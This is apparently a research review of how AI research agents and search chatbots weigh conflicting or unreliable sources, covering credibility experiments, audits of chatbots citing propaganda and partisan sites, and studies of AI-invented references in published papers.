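Google's agent clearly distinguished between institutions, accepting false conclusions from the least authoritative ones only 8% of the time. It received the documents as supplied files rather than search results, which may have affected how much it trusted them. The open-source agents gave more weight to a document's format than to its institution, which is worrying because anyone can make a document look like a paper. They also gave more weight to blogs than to news articles, which is hard to justify on grounds of credibility.

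In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 did better when a false claim came from a less respectable source, but it still got most tasks wrong. It got 12 of 100 tasks right whether the claim came from a trade review or an official audit report, and 35 when it came from an anonymous forum post. The forum post also used hedged wording, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Measuring how a report handles disagreement

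An agent that can't settle a conflict between sources can still report it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether it does. The method splits a report into separate claims. A language model then compares each claim with every source document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

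This produces two scores, and lower is better for both. The first is the share of claims that are conflicted. The second is the fraction of documents that contradict a claim, out of those that either support or contradict it, averaged over all claims.

Suppose a report claims that smart thermostats cut gas use and that they take an hour to install. Three trials support the first claim and one contradicts it, while two installers support the second. One of the two claims is conflicted, so the first score is 0.5. The second score is the average of 1/4 and 0, or 0.125. If the report had said that three trials found savings and one found none, all four trials would support at least part of the sentence. The method counts partial support as support, so both scores would fall to zero.

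With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified conflicts correctly 93.5% of the time on 2,293 claims with known labels. Splitting sentences into claims can still distort the result. For example, "Trial A found savings, but trial B found none" can become two claims, each contradicted by one of the trials. A report that names its sources carefully, as historians recommend, might then score worse than one that combines their findings in a vague sentence.

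*ConflictScore* measures whether a report acknowledges disagreement, not which side deserves belief, so it treats all documents alike. It needs no reliability ratings, so it is easy to apply to any set of documents. But a report that rightly dismisses a conspiracy website gets a worse score than one that presents it as a serious alternative. Repeated copies of a claim also distort the second score. If nine websites repeat one false story and a single official record contradicts it, a report that follows the record scores 0.9 on that claim, which is worse than the 0.1 for a report that follows the websites.

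Liu, Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting documents by trustworthiness. If each of the nine copies counted as a ninth of a document, the report that followed the record would score 0.5. Someone would still have to choose the weights, which is the judgement the agent was supposed to make.

### Knowing which source is better and relying on it

These results could mean that models can't judge credibility, or that they can but don't unless someone asks. The most direct evidence comes from *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), which tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In each scenario, two sources disagree, and the model sees how often each has been right before. In one request, the model has to say which source has the better record. In another, it has to choose which account to believe. The researchers then swap the two records and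 measure how much the model's choices change.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Change in choices when the records swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models could identify which source had the better record of accuracy, but they differed in whether they used that record. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had been right more often, without any reminder. GPT-5.4 nearly ignored past accuracy but still weighed its sources by whether their reports came from independent evidence, which changed its choices by 70 points.

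Other experiments also found abilities that models didn't use. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 scored 91% when the researchers gave it all the records along with the false summary. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with access to search had all judged misleading. Three of those models also ran the research agents, where they often believed the same documents when they were mixed in with many other pages, though they had rejected them when checking them was their only task.

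The results for statistics are less clear. All six of Pradhan and Goley's models spotted the flaw in the impossible retention figure at least 95% of the time when asked to review it by itself. But they also criticised every valid claim, so a reader couldn't have used their criticism to tell good sources from bad. The impossible advertising statistic takes more specialised knowledge to detect, and the models seem to lack the ability, since even the best one named the flaw only 23% of the time.

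Models sometimes endorsed a source even after noticing a flaw in it. When estimating customer retention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its reasoning traces but still endorsed the source in about half of those. In one trace, it called the interval suspicious but still gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

The second reading therefore fits better when the model is given the evidence of credibility. But "unless asked" is too optimistic, because the agents on the invented web failed even after a warning. These experiments also mostly give the model the information it needs, such as a source's track record, and don't test whether an agent would investigate an unfamiliar publisher on its own, which the fact checkers did very well.

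### Prompts and training that might help

General warnings help a little. A plain instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy in *DRNOISE* from 12% to 28%. More specific instructions, which told the model to distinguish summaries from the records behind them, raised it to 67%. But those instructions described the kind of falsehood in the test, which a user doesn't normally know in advance.

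Pradhan and Goley tried something similar with a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. They conclude that prompts make models sceptical of everything instead of more discerning, but their figures are more encouraging than that. The table gives the index for a lone dissenter with valid statistics and for one with impossible statistics.

| Model | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
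|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The checklist widened the gap between how much the models relied on valid statistics and how much they relied on impossible ones, and it did so for all six models. GPT-5.4 cut its reliance on the impossible statistics nearly in half and hardly changed its treatment of the valid ones. But the two Claude models that relied less on the impossible statistics also relied less on the valid ones, and OLMo and Qwen relied more on the impossible statistics than before.

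Telling a model how to weigh sources can also work. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models an orderly record of the evidence, then added a principle for weighting it. This raised the influence of past accuracy by 39 and 47 percentage points in the two larger models but had no comparable effect on the smallest. More information helped reduce the preferences that Song and colleagues found. Agents relied less on a site's name when the researchers supplied the details missing from its listing.

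Checking the finished report is less dependable. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent verify DeerFlow's reports claim by claim. This lowered the share of misled reports from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. Combining the check with a warning at the start gave the best result for two models, but for the third it worked slightly worse than either measure alone. The checking agent searched the same polluted pool of documents, so it could find the falsehood again and take it as confirmation.

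Liu, Halfaker and colleagues told models which of their claims the sources disputed and asked them to answer again. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose by 1 to 4 points. They also had one model, gpt-oss-20b, rate how trustworthy each document was, and its accuracy went from 85.03% to 85.19%. That is about one more correct answer per 600 questions, too small a difference to show that the ratings helped.

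Training has produced the clearest improvement, but only on the narrow problem of models being swayed by repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences. It also worked on types of source not included in the training. The prompt alone wasn't enough in most cases. However, the method preserves the model's original ranking of sources, so a model that trusts the wrong sources will still trust them, and more consistently than before.

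Training can also create bad preferences. When Song and colleagues trained agents on examples in which one site usually had the better item, the agents learned to favour that site. Balancing the examples reduced an existing preference. A developer who rewards an agent for correct answers could likewise teach it that certain publishers are always right.

Developers can also reward an agent for judging sources well. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) covers models that score an agent's work for use in training. When sources conflict, the agent passes only if it names the source it prefers and gives a principled reason, for example that a regulator's approval letter is more authoritative and more recent than an old blog post. An agent could learn to pass by always citing the most official source, so the training examples would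 need to include cases where the blog is right.

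## Which sources deployed AI search systems cite

Chatbots that search the live web mostly cite reputable sites, but several audits have found propaganda or disguised campaign material in about half of the chatbots' answers. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things.

The audits cover chatbots with search, the AI summaries above search results, and models accessed through an API. None tested a research agent or reported results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Several name the product but not the model behind it.

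### Four chatbots and 100 debunked claims

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots that can search the web, in the second half of 2025. They used 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They put each claim to each chatbot in six wordings, three written as if by a user who wanted to check the claim and three as if by a user who already believed it. A program typed the questions into the chatbots' public websites, so the answers were what an ordinary user would have seen.

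The team then looked up each cited site in Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates about 8,000 sites for factual accuracy. They added their own rules, counting government sites, fact-checkers and research publications as credible, social media as mixed, and known disinformation sites as low. The credibility rate is the share of rated sources that are credible, and the non-credibility rate is the share rated low. The two don't add up to 100% because some sites fall in between.

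| Chatbot | Credibility rate | Non-credibility rate | Sources per conversation | Conversations with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

Only about one in 50 of GPT-5's rated sources was unreliable, but it cited so many sources that disinformation turned up in 15% of its conversations. The chatbots with the longest source lists also had the lowest credibility rates. This is weak evidence that longer lists cause lower credibility rates, because the comparison covers only four products, which may search the web in different ways.

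The non-credibility rate also varied by topic. GPT-4o's was 1.3% on health and 4.6% on the war in Ukraine. GPT-5's rate was highest on climate change (3.4%) and Qwen Chat's on local claims (2.5%). On the war, the four chatbots together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. The user's apparent beliefs had less effect. GPT-4o's rate rose from 1.8% to 2.7% when the user already believed the claim, a difference within the margin of error, and Perplexity's didn't rise.

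Vykopal and colleagues left unrated sites out of both rates to avoid biasing the results, but this could hide a much larger share of unreliable sites. Suppose a chatbot cites 100 sites, of which 60 are credible, 2 are unreliable, 18 fall in between and 20 have no rating. The non-credibility rate is then 2/80, or 2.5%. If half of the unrated sites were unreliable, the true rate would be 12%. New propaganda sites start out unrated, so the method is weakest on the sites that readers most need help judging. Qwen Chat, which looks good in the table, cited the largest share of unrated sites.

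The choice of claims probably raised the credibility rates as well. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim, and about 89% of GPT-4o and GPT-5 conversations cited at least one fact-checking site. Fact-checkers accounted for 35% of Perplexity's citations. A chatbot would have to find other sources for a question that no fact-checker has examined.

### Campaign sites that look like local newspapers

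Local elections are a harder test because few independent outlets cover them. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, published an audit of seven chatbots in *Politico* on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the questions involved twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. At least one such site appeared in 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%), and only one answer told the reader that a site was partisan. In 13 answers (7.7%), the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

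Readers can learn little about these outlets from their names. American Independent Media runs The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation runs The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a local outlet unconnected to The Alaska Independent, reported who runs the two sites.

ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 70.8% of its answers, the highest rate of the seven chatbots, and Grok did so in 29.2%, the lowest. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 85% for ChatGPT and from 15% to 49% for Grok. The other five chatbots are too close to rank. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the progressive networks had published far more articles, so the difference doesn't show that the chatbots are biased toward left-leaning sites.

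A month later NPR, the American public broadcaster, tested ChatGPT on competitive races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT cited a different network of sites posing as local news in 19 answers, about half the total (Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*, 2026). When NPR asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann, and NPR could not find out who ran the site.

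A search system that looks for pages matching the question will favour such a site, because hardly anyone else has written about a House candidate's plan for affordability. Citing it isn't always wrong, since a campaign is well placed to know what its candidate has promised, though not to judge whose plan is best. But the reader needs to know that the source is a campaign. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so developers can evidently do something about the problem.

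### Foreign propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports the most favourable audit, which also involved NewsGuard. In mid-July, researchers tested six chatbots with search, three kinds of AI search summary and four ordinary search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?").

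The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the premise or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's summaries debunked fewer than half.

Chatbots also failed less often than search engines, even though NPR graded the search engines leniently. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. NPR was also lenient with the chatbots in this comparison, counting an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all, so a bad answer could pass with a caveat near the end. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

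The chatbots cited state media about as often as the search engines linked to it, so citing less of it does not explain their success. Some of their answers did warn the reader about these sources. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. A count of bad citations would miss such warnings. But Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Those sources may have misled it, or the hardest questions may have had few other sources.

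*Introducing NewsBench*, a much larger audit published by Forum AI in May 2026, gives a less favourable picture. It covers 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. About 15% cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. On foreign policy questions, the share was 35% overall and 51% for ChatGPT. Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. Over 45% of answers cited a commercial source such as a retailer, bank or consulting firm. On a question about liberals' views of gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, which sells firearms supplies.

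Forum AI's results also suggest that good sources don't guarantee a correct answer. Claude had the highest average score for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained a factual error, compared with 9% of ChatGPT's. These scores came from automated judges that agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI found buried errors most often in polished answers with the strongest-looking citations.

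Other audits have focused on wars. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost one fifth of the answers cited Russian state sources, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek*, a summary of the research.

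Two British organisations tested models mainly through APIs. One of them, the think tank Demos, based its test on 50 stories from a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner paramilitaries. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of answers endorsed the group's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the group was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the story. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of ChatGPT.

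The fact-checking organisation Full Fact found 39 major errors in AI answers to questions about viral claims over five months, but it did not publish the total number of answers, so the error rate is unknown. Many errors concerned fake or mislabelled pictures rather than bad sources. In one sourcing error, a Gemini model generated a claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models and said that its own consumer website consistently debunked the same claims.

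### How the questions shape the result

| Audit | What it tested | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, September 2026 | Seven chatbots | Elections, involving twelve partisan sites | 48.2% of answers cited one |
| NPR, October 2026 | ChatGPT | Competitive House races | About half cited a lookalike site |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | Six chatbots with search, plus search summaries | 15 false stories from foreign states | Chatbots debunked about 75% |
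| Forum AI, May 2026 | Four chatbots | News, policy and consumer topics | 15% cited foreign state media |
| Foundation for Defense of Democracies, March 2026 | Major AI platforms | Global conflicts | 57% contained state-aligned propaganda |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Four chatbots | War in Ukraine | Almost 20% cited Russian state sources |
| Demos, 2026 | Five models, at least partly through APIs | 50 stories from one propaganda group | 52% rejected the story |
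| Full Fact, August 2026 | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok models through APIs | Viral claims, before and after a fact check | 39 major errors, total not given |

The biggest difference is probably whether anyone had published a rebuttal. Full Fact asked its questions just before it published each fact check and again afterwards. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair window or misread a Green Party video gave the right answer the second time. However, two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth after Full Fact had debunked it. The comparison still supports a finding by Morgan Wack, a political scientist whom NPR interviewed, that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. For example, the monastery that Russia shelled in June 2026 had much more news coverage than a House race in Michigan has.

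The auditors also defined failure differently. NPR and NewsGuard's August test judged the answer's conclusion, so a chatbot could cite Russian state media, call it propaganda and pass. For its 15% figure, Forum AI counted any citation to a state media outlet, even where a Chinese newspaper is a sensible source for China's position. The difference matters less for the September audit, because only one of the 168 answers identified a partisan site as such.

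Partisan sourcing looks more common when counted by answer than by source. If a chatbot cites 20 sites per answer and each has an independent 3.2% chance of being partisan, about 48% of its answers will cite at least one partisan site (1 − 0.968²⁰). Reports could therefore describe the same chatbot as citing partisan sites in about half its answers or as choosing non-partisan sites about 97% of the time.

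The wording and language of a question can also change the results. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, ChatGPT cited Russian sources nearly three times as often when the question was manipulative as when it was neutral, according to The Insider. Questions about military conscription in Ukraine and perceptions of NATO drew citations of Russian sources 28.5% of the time, compared with 10% or less for questions about war crimes and refugees. Euronews (2026) reports that Policy Genome, a research project, also found that the language of a question affects how likely the answer is to contain propaganda. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek about the Taiwanese petition in Mandarin, the chatbot cited the Russian outlet Sputnik and repeated the false claim that ChatGPT had questioned when asked in English. Because this compares two different chatbots, language may not explain the difference.

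flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post about the Demos study, objects that audits built on propaganda stories mainly measure how chatbots respond to trick questions, and Google told NPR that its questions were "rare". Invented stories also appear mostly on the sites that invented them, so a search may return little else. Traffic data show that the problem also occurs in ordinary use, but on a limited scale. Espreso reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025, a fraction of the major outlets' traffic.

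Some of the disagreement is only in how the results are presented. In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) called it "alarming" that leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time. NPR wrote in a headline that chatbots did "surprisingly well" when they debunked about three quarters of false stories and failed to debunk about a quarter. The two results are close, although the definitions differ.

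### Source ratings and what they miss

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. In its May statement, it announced that its ratings "now appear" in ChatGPT and Gemini responses, but neither OpenAI nor Google built them in. Readers see them only if they install NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month. In June 2026, NewsGuard also launched a rival chatbot, which draws only on 12,000 publishers that the company rates as reliable. It advertises this chatbot as free of sites posing as local news, the problem it found in competitors in its September audit.

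That is a reason to replicate the September audit independently, but not to dismiss it. Other people can open the cited sites and see who runs them, and NPR found a similar pattern with its own questions. NewsGuard also helped produce the August results, which favored its competitors. Its advertising figures deserve more caution. In its June launch statement, NewsGuard said leading models spread false claims 35% of the time, higher than the 28.79% it had given six weeks earlier. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) dates a 35% figure from NewsGuard to August 2025, so the June number may have been ten months old.

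Even a well-made rating applies to a whole site rather than to a specific claim. NewsGuard gives TASS, the Russian state news agency, 15 points out of 100, but TASS may still be the best source for the wording of a Kremlin announcement. Conversely, Vykopal and colleagues treat government sites as credible, but a ministry can be a poor source on its own conduct.

Republished articles can also get past a rating. The Insider reports that ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's reprint of an article by RT, another Russian state outlet. A filter that blocked RT's own address would have let this copy through. To catch it, an evaluator has to trace the article to its origin, as the historians recommend.

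Credibility ratings also miss sources that the answer doesn't cite. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied about 14,000 real conversations and found that models with search often don't credit relevant pages they have read. An agent could take an idea from a propaganda site, cite a newspaper for it and still get a perfect credibility rate.

### What an audit of research agents would add

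The nearest evidence on research agents comes from GPT-5's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons for longer before answering. GPT-5 used this mode in 58 of its 600 conversations with Vykopal and colleagues. The credibility rate in those conversations was 85.8%, compared with 69.8% in the rest, and the non-credibility rate was 0.4%, compared with 2.2%. The improvement appeared in all five topics. But GPT-5 selected the mode automatically, so the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

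Research agents reason at length, which could help them in the same way, but they also cite more sources. You.com's agent averaged 57 sources per report in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit. If 2% of sources were unreliable and these were spread evenly across reports, a report with 57 sources would have a 68% chance of containing at least one. If unreliable sources cluster on certain topics, fewer reports would contain one.

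An audit of agents should also record how often they cite the original source of a claim. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* tested whether eight search tools could find the right article, publisher and link, and more than 60% of the answers were wrong.

Retracted papers need a separate check, because a rating of the journal's website won't identify them. If the journal retracted the thermostat trial because the researchers had misread the meters, a citation to it could still pass all of Onweller and colleagues' tests and come from a credible site. An evaluator would have to look up every cited paper in a database of retractions, and count against the agent only those retracted before it wrote its report. A report that cites the trial and says it was retracted should pass.

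AI-written pages are harder to count, since no register lists them and a carefully produced one may be accurate. NewsGuard flags AI-generated content farms, but only as whole sites. An evaluator could instead treat an AI-written page like any other secondary source and trace where its facts came from.

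## Whether invented references are entering the published record

Invented references are entering the published record, and their number has grown quickly since mid-2024. They are still rare, making up between 0.2% and 2% of references in four large archives of research papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 146,932 invented references entered those archives in 2025. An audit of biomedical papers found a similarly steep rise but a much lower rate, probably because it could check only some of the references.

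### Counting references that match nothing

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers from 2020 onwards. Some of the papers came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), which are preprint servers where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The rest came from a 10% random sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

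They tested only whether a work with the cited title exists:

1. A program looked up each title in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and allowed for small differences in wording. It found 95.1% of them.
2. GPT-4o-mini set aside references to news articles, policy documents and other non-academic sources. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The model extracted the titles again, in case the software had picked up a journal's name by mistake, and the program repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
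4. The team searched Google Scholar for the rest. They accepted a reference if the paper turned up there or if at least three records cited the same title.

Many references that fail all four steps are real. Some appeared in obscure journals, and software misread the titles of others. References also failed for these reasons at a fairly stable rate before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Zhao and colleagues use that rate as a baseline and count only the excess as invented.

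Suppose an archive receives a million references a month, and the share that match nothing rises from 1.0% in November 2022 to 1.4% in August 2025. At the old rate, 10,000 references would have gone unmatched in August 2025. The actual number is 14,000, so an estimated 4,000 are invented. The calculation doesn't identify which ones, and any one of the 14,000 has only a 29% chance of being invented. Epidemiologists do something similar when they estimate an epidemic's toll from the number of deaths above the usual level, without knowing what killed each person.

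| Archive | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the total because it is much larger. The estimates stop in August 2025, so the annual figure of 146,932 includes a projection for the remaining months that assumes exponential growth.

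The method depends on the ordinary failure rate staying at its 2022 level. If authors have since begun to cite more works that the indexes miss, some of the excess is real papers. Other choices lower the estimate. A real title with invented authors counts as a match, and so does an invented paper that three others have already cited. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also left out the 18.2% of references that gave no title (*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*), and they think the true number is probably higher than their estimate.

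The evidence that AI caused the rise is circumstantial but fairly strong. Papers whose abstracts look AI-written contain more invented references, and the two rates correlate at 0.44 across arXiv's subfields. Researchers who cite invented references tend to work in small teams and to have published less before 2023. Most affected papers contain a few invented references among many real ones, so careless use of AI by many people explains the pattern better than a few wholly fake papers would.

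### What journals and moderators miss

To see whether journals remove invented references, Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that each had at least one unmatched reference and checked their published versions. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

The sample contains only papers that journals accepted. The 85.3% therefore shows how rarely journals fix references in the papers they publish, but not how many papers they reject because of their references.

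Journals may reject many submissions that contain invented references. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, quotes an editor who rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, told the reporters that it flags roughly ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. The company benefits if people believe that screening works, and journals reject many of those submissions for other reasons. Even so, both accounts suggest that only some of the invented references in submissions reach the published record.

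arXiv's moderators let through an estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to them. They don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably stopped the rest mainly because those papers had other faults.

### Naming individual fabrications

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published a letter in *The Lancet* about nearly 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, dating from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their program used the identifier in each reference to fetch a record, then compared that record with the reference. If they didn't match, it filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the cited work. A work missing from all four counted as fabricated, and any other counted as a real paper with a wrong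 identifier.

The resulting list identifies 4,046 references in 2,810 papers, so journals can act on them. The program's precision was 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the listed references may be real.

Topaz's team reports about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). One in 277 is about 36 papers per 10,000, so the affected papers in early 2026 averaged 1.6 fabricated references each.

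Zhao and colleagues give a percentage of references instead, so comparing the two results requires a conversion. Topaz's team verified 97.1 million references, or about 39 per paper. A rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers is therefore 56.9 in about 390,000 references, or 0.015%. Zhao and colleagues' figure for the same archive is 0.27%, about 18 times as high.

The most likely reason is that Topaz's team could check only references with identifiers. Practical Neurology lists this among the study's limitations, and adds that the team estimated how many of its detections were right but not how many fabrications it missed. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so it enters the audit only if a model or a publisher's software attaches another paper's identifier to it. The other invented references would be among the 23% of references that the team left out. If about 1.1% of those omitted references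 were invented, the two audits would agree. That rate is plausible, but it assumes that the omitted references explain the whole gap, and some of the gap could come from upward drift in the baseline of Zhao and colleagues' data.

The timing is also hard to explain. In both audits, the steepest rise began in mid-2024. Topaz's team points out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper, so AI-assisted papers would have reached PubMed Central late. But preprints show the same pattern without that delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began to use AI search tools and research agents around that time. Neither audit recorded which tools authors used, so this remains a guess.

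### Most suspicious references are not invented

Three teams checked suspicious references from computer science by hand. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) covers research on computing education for a conference in February 2027. Naddaf and Quill similarly checked papers from five large publishers, across all fields.

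| Study | Papers searched | Flagged by software | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | 56,381 (2020–2025) | 2,530 references | 739 (29%), of which 603 were untraceable |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 (2024–2025) | 2,950 papers | 295 papers (10%) |
| Denny and colleagues | 5,225 (2021–2026) | 464 references | 30 (6%) |
| Naddaf and Quill | More than 4,000 (2025) | 100 papers judged most suspicious | 65 papers |

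In all three computer science studies, most of the references that the software flagged were not invented. Those flagged in Denny and colleagues' study included many that cited real papers but left out an author. In a related check of 828 references with apparent mistakes in the author list, they found that 229 were correct in the published PDF and garbled only in the publisher's database. An automatic check that relied on the database would have wrongly attributed the publisher's errors to the papers' authors.

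A paper with several flagged references is much more likely to contain an invented one than a paper with a single flag. A person confirmed an invented reference in about 5% of the papers where Sakai and colleagues' software flagged one reference, and in 77% of those where it flagged four or more.

Hand-checking also finds fabrications that the larger audits can't detect. Of the 30 fabricated references that Denny and colleagues found, only 13 were entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors. Zhao and colleagues' method would have accepted all 17, as would the software behind *GhostCite*, because both compare only titles. Thirty references from 14 papers are too few to correct the larger audits' estimates, but they suggest that title searches may miss a large share of fabrications.

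All three studies found an increase. Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At the largest computing education conference, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. In *GhostCite*, the share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025.

That last increase looks less dramatic given that the rate of untraceable references before chatbots would account for more than half of the 2025 figure. Some errors have nothing to do with AI. One wrong title for a well-known paper, AugMix, appeared in 16 conference papers, probably because the "cite" button on a popular reviewing site supplied it. Sakai and colleagues warn against penalising authors solely because a reference can't be found, since they may have copied it from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

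Extrapolating from their 65 confirmed papers, Naddaf and Quill estimate that more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 are affected. The estimate is rough because they checked only the 100 most suspicious papers by hand, so they probably missed some, and because smaller publishers may have higher or lower rates than the five they sampled.

### Asking a model to check

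*GhostCite* also tests how often models invent references, which happens because they generate plausible text. The team asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and got about 332,000 usable ones. The share that matched no real work ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.8% and GPT-5 at 50.9%. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the test is weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

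The researchers then gave the same models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked which were which. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Only Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 beat chance, with 56%, and it did so by rejecting 94 of the 100.

A score below chance suggests the references were unusually misleading. The invalid ones had got past peer reviewers and included real papers with wrong details. The researchers enabled web search through a third-party service, which may not have given the models the full search tools their developers offer. The result is therefore a good reason not to ask a model for its opinion of a reference, but weaker evidence against software that looks the reference up and shows the user what it found.

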